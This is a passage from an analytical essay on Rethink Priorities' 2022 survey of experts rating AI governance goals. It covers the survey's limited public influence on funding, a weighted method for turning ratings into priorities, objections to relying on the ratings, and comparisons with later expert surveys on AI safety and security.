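Rethink Priorities used the survey more directly in a database of policy ideas that the US government might carry out within five to ten years, a project Aird mentioned on the Hear This Idea podcast. The survey was one of the database's two largest sources. The database rates ideas loosely for impact and feasibility and does not cover possible harms well, so it includes many of the survey's ideas but few of the respondents' objections to them.

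There seems to be no public example of a grant that changed because of the survey. In a review of its first five years, Rethink Priorities wrote that its AI governance team had helped influence strategy at Open Philanthropy, but it named no grant. It also admitted that its biggest early mistake was not planning how each project would influence decisions, and that it had published less of its impact tracking than it intended. In October 2023, *How Rethink Priorities’ Research could inform your grantmaking* (Greig, Wildeford and Davis, 2023) offered the think tank's services to other funders. The only case it described in any detail was an assessment of a charity that broadcasts family planning information by radio. Advice to funders is often private, so the survey may have changed grants without any public record.

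### From ratings to a decision

Aird has proposed a method for setting priorities, and the survey supplies only part of what it needs. He would first weight each theory of victory by how much attention it deserves. This weight differs from the theory's chance of success, because a plan might be likely to succeed without help, or might matter mainly in worlds where the risk is low anyway. He would then score how much each intermediate goal helps or hurts each theory, and do the same for the concrete actions that serve each goal. Multiplying the scores by the weights and adding them up gives a rough order in which to start work.

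Here is an invented example with three theories and two goals:

| Goal | US-led | Multilateral | Company-led | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | +2 | +2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Export controls | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

With the first set of weights, chip tracking scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4, and export controls score 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.2. With the second set, which suits someone who has more faith in a multilateral regime, chip tracking still scores 1.4 but export controls score −0.6.

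Export controls are harmful in this example whenever the multilateral theory has more weight than the US-led one, so a funder considering them has to decide which of the two deserves more weight. That decision doesn't affect chip tracking, because its total stays the same when weight moves from one theory to the other. Chip tracking would look poor only to someone who expected success to depend almost entirely on the companies.

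The survey can't fill in the middle of this table because respondents gave each goal a single overall rating. An average of 0 for export controls could mean that plans conflict over them, which would be worth resolving, or that the controls hardly matter.

Anyone with the raw answers could partly estimate how respondents' theories of victory affect their ratings by grouping them according to the theory they proposed. If the 107 people divided evenly among five theories, each group would have about 21 members. With a standard deviation of 1.3, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' averages would be about ±0.8 points (1.96 × 1.3 × √(2/21)), so the comparison would detect little besides large differences. Members of different groups may also disagree about facts, so it would not isolate the effect of the theory.

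Asking respondents to rate each goal under each theory would give clearer results but take a long time. With 53 goals and five theories, each person would have to give 265 ratings, and Aird estimates that respondents had already spent several hours each on the original survey. A shorter survey could include just the ten or so goals whose value seems to depend most on the theory.

Even a complete table would miss how the goals affect one another, because adding up scores treats each goal separately. Muehlhauser had mixed feelings about export controls, but he thought the controls on chipmaking equipment help keep the supply chain unified, so that governments can apply later safety rules to it. If so, export controls are worth more to a funder who also backs security features on chips. Aird did not expect anyone to seriously calculate all this, and he thought the numbers would not be very robust.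 He valued having a best guess to act on while people learn more.

### What to study and where to work

Aird advises researchers to study how to achieve the goals that respondents confidently favored, and whether to pursue the goals on which they were divided or unsure. He also suggests studying uncertainties that affect many goals, such as how competently a government would act if it took the risk seriously.

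When people disagree, Aird suggested interviewing them, arranging debates and looking for cruxes, the points where a change of mind would change the conclusion. He would first try to find out why if nearly everyone is unsure.

A second round of questions might have settled some of this with little extra work. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round Delphi study to examine tensions in European AI governance. In a Delphi study, organisers typically show respondents a summary of everyone's answers and then question them again. Respondents to the 2022 survey said they were fairly open to changing their minds, and another round would have shown whether they did.

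Some questions are better answered by trying things. Aird pointed out that if officials find an early version of a policy absurd, and would reject it even if the case for it were stronger, nobody needs to study how good it would be. He thought the survey gave people something of a mandate to pursue well-liked goals, provided they first talked to a few others about their particular plan.

Even if the survey supports funding a goal, a particular person may do better to work on something else. A funder can change priorities fairly quickly, but a person gets much better at a job over several years and loses a lot by switching whenever another goal looks more urgent. Aird compared such switching to small children playing football, who all chase the ball and leave nobody in position. The obstacles to funding a goal also differ from the obstacles to working on it. Aird believed that regulations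 made it hard to send grants to India, though someone already living there might do useful work, and that his own British and Australian background would make it hard for him to get a US national security job.

He therefore wanted people to rule out the weaker goals and then choose mostly by personal fit. He put the cut-off at around the top 25 in one place and around the top 30 in another. The list had only 53 goals, so by this advice the ranking can help someone choosing a career rule out roughly the bottom half, but it gives little reason to prefer the third goal to the twentieth. Each goal also covers many different jobs. Someone who wants to improve cybersecurity could do technical research, work on policy or campaign.

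On the question of fit, Aird thought students overestimate how far their existing expertise commits them. Someone with half a degree in one subject could probably learn another within three years. He suggested that students spend at least 15 minutes imagining that all their current projects had stopped, and asking what they would do next with the same skills.

### Objections to relying on the ratings

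A commenter on johnswentworth's *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023) argued that polling is the wrong way to find good goals. The commenter said researchers should start from the end they want, such as humanity surviving AI, and work backwards, attacking their own ideas, identifying the main barriers and gathering information about the available options. The aim would be to discover valuable goals that nobody has thought of.

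Aird and the critic disagree less than it might appear, because Aird's three-layer method also works backwards from a desired outcome. The critic is probably right that surveys are a poor way to discover goals, since respondents' own suggestions were so vague. But people who reason carefully from the same outcome still reach different answers, as the theories of victory show. Funders have to deal with that disagreement, and a survey can at least show them where it lies.

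The critic acknowledged that surveys can create common knowledge, where people know something and know that others know it too. This matters when one person acting alone can do damage. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each funder could see that most of their peers expected harm, they would avoid some of those mistakes.

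However, that only works if people can see the results and discuss them. The survey's sharing policy may have benefits, but restricting discussion hinders the one use that even this critic accepts.

The respondents also belong to one small community and may all be wrong in the same way. Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If respondents' errors have a correlation of only 0.2, 107 opinions are about as informative as five independent ones (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/107) ≈ 4.8), and asking 1,000 people from the same community would barely help. The margins of error on the averages therefore indicate how well the survey measured the community's opinion, but provide very little evidence about whether that opinion is correct.

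Other surveys of the same circle can't settle the matter. Organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, and 19 replied. Some of them may well have answered the Rethink Priorities survey too. A better check would come from people with different backgrounds, such as the 111 national security professionals whom the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed in 2026. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that nearly a quarter of them had at least 20 years in government, whereas Aird guessed in 2023 that the median age in his own field was about 26. IST asked about topics such as loss of control and military uses of AI, so its results don't directly test the 53 ratings, but someone could ask a similar group to rate the same goals.

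Open Philanthropy's role as funder is a related concern. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in its five-year review that relying heavily on a few donors limited the projects it could take on. Respondents who hoped for grants also had a reason to favour spending. Being equally generous to every goal would not change the order, but favouring their own specialities would distort it, most of all where many respondents shared one.

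The survey's age also limits how far its results can guide decisions. Aird conceded that events since ChatGPT had changed what work was needed, and he expected a later survey to find more enthusiasm for raising awareness of the risks in companies and governments. By June 2023, his team had decided to put somewhat less effort into strategic clarity for the time being, partly because strategic research was going out of date faster. IST's more recent survey faces the same problem. It closed on 15 July 2026, and in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, IST's AI security policy director, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, remarked on how much had happened since.

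Some ratings go out of date faster than others. Support for advocacy depends on who is already listening, which changed within months, while support for monitoring clusters depends more on how companies train large models. Aird suggested in the announcement's comments that his team might run an updated survey in a year or two, but none seems to have appeared. By the time Rethink Priorities reviewed its work in 2023, members of his department were working under a new name.

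### How other expert surveys compare

The nearest thing to a successor is a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which Open Philanthropy (2024) supported through a grant to Rethink Priorities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They deliberately left out governance and suggested it as a subject for future surveys.

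Their questions separated importance from tractability, which the 2022 survey combined. Respondents rated how far solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to progress measurably with that sum, including supply chain protection and some attempts to understand what happens inside models. The 2022 survey might have given such a goal only a middling rating, and a funder with $100 million would not have known to reconsider it.

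Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* has a similar split between its most cost-effective priorities, which are basic ones such as shared resources and incident response procedures, and its most important ones, which tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

Experts agree much more when asked whether a practice is good. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found that 98% of its 51 respondents supported each of several practices, such as assessing risks before releasing a model. Companies would have to do the work, rather than the respondents, and supporting one practice doesn't take money away from another.

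The 2022 question did not impose a budget either, because respondents could have given all 53 goals a 3. But it named a sum and a funder, which encourages respondents to consider other uses for the money. Aird and Räuker also included some goals they expected people to dislike, which must account for part of the difference in agreement.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is more helpful here because the same experts answered both kinds of question. The leading measures had more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk. When experts chose their preferred combinations of measures, the figure was more than 40%. Both figures are minimums, so they don't give the exact size of the drop, but one would expect lower support when people have to choose.

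| Survey | Replies | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | 107 of 229 | Funding for 53 governance goals | Clear favourites, some goals disliked |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 of 92 | 50 practices for AI companies | Agreement, on average, with all 50 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 | Importance of 105 technical areas, and progress from $10 million | 52 of 53 found at least one area promising |

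The near-unanimous result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because respondents chose which areas to rate and O'Brien and colleagues encouraged them to stay within their own expertise. Specialists usually think their problem is important and that more money would help. Their survey also collected only 546 assessments across 105 areas, or about five per area. The top area, on predicting how abilities emerge as models grow, ranked first based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. Rethink Priorities asked more people about fewer goals, which makes its averages steadier, though many respondents must have rated goals outside their speciality.

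Open publication has made the IAPS survey easier to use, and IAPS cited it when advising the US government on its 2025 plan for AI research and development. But O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how strongly they agreed or disagreed that the work would reduce severe harm, so a funder who shares Muehlhauser's worry about doing harm would still need the negative half of the 2022 scale.
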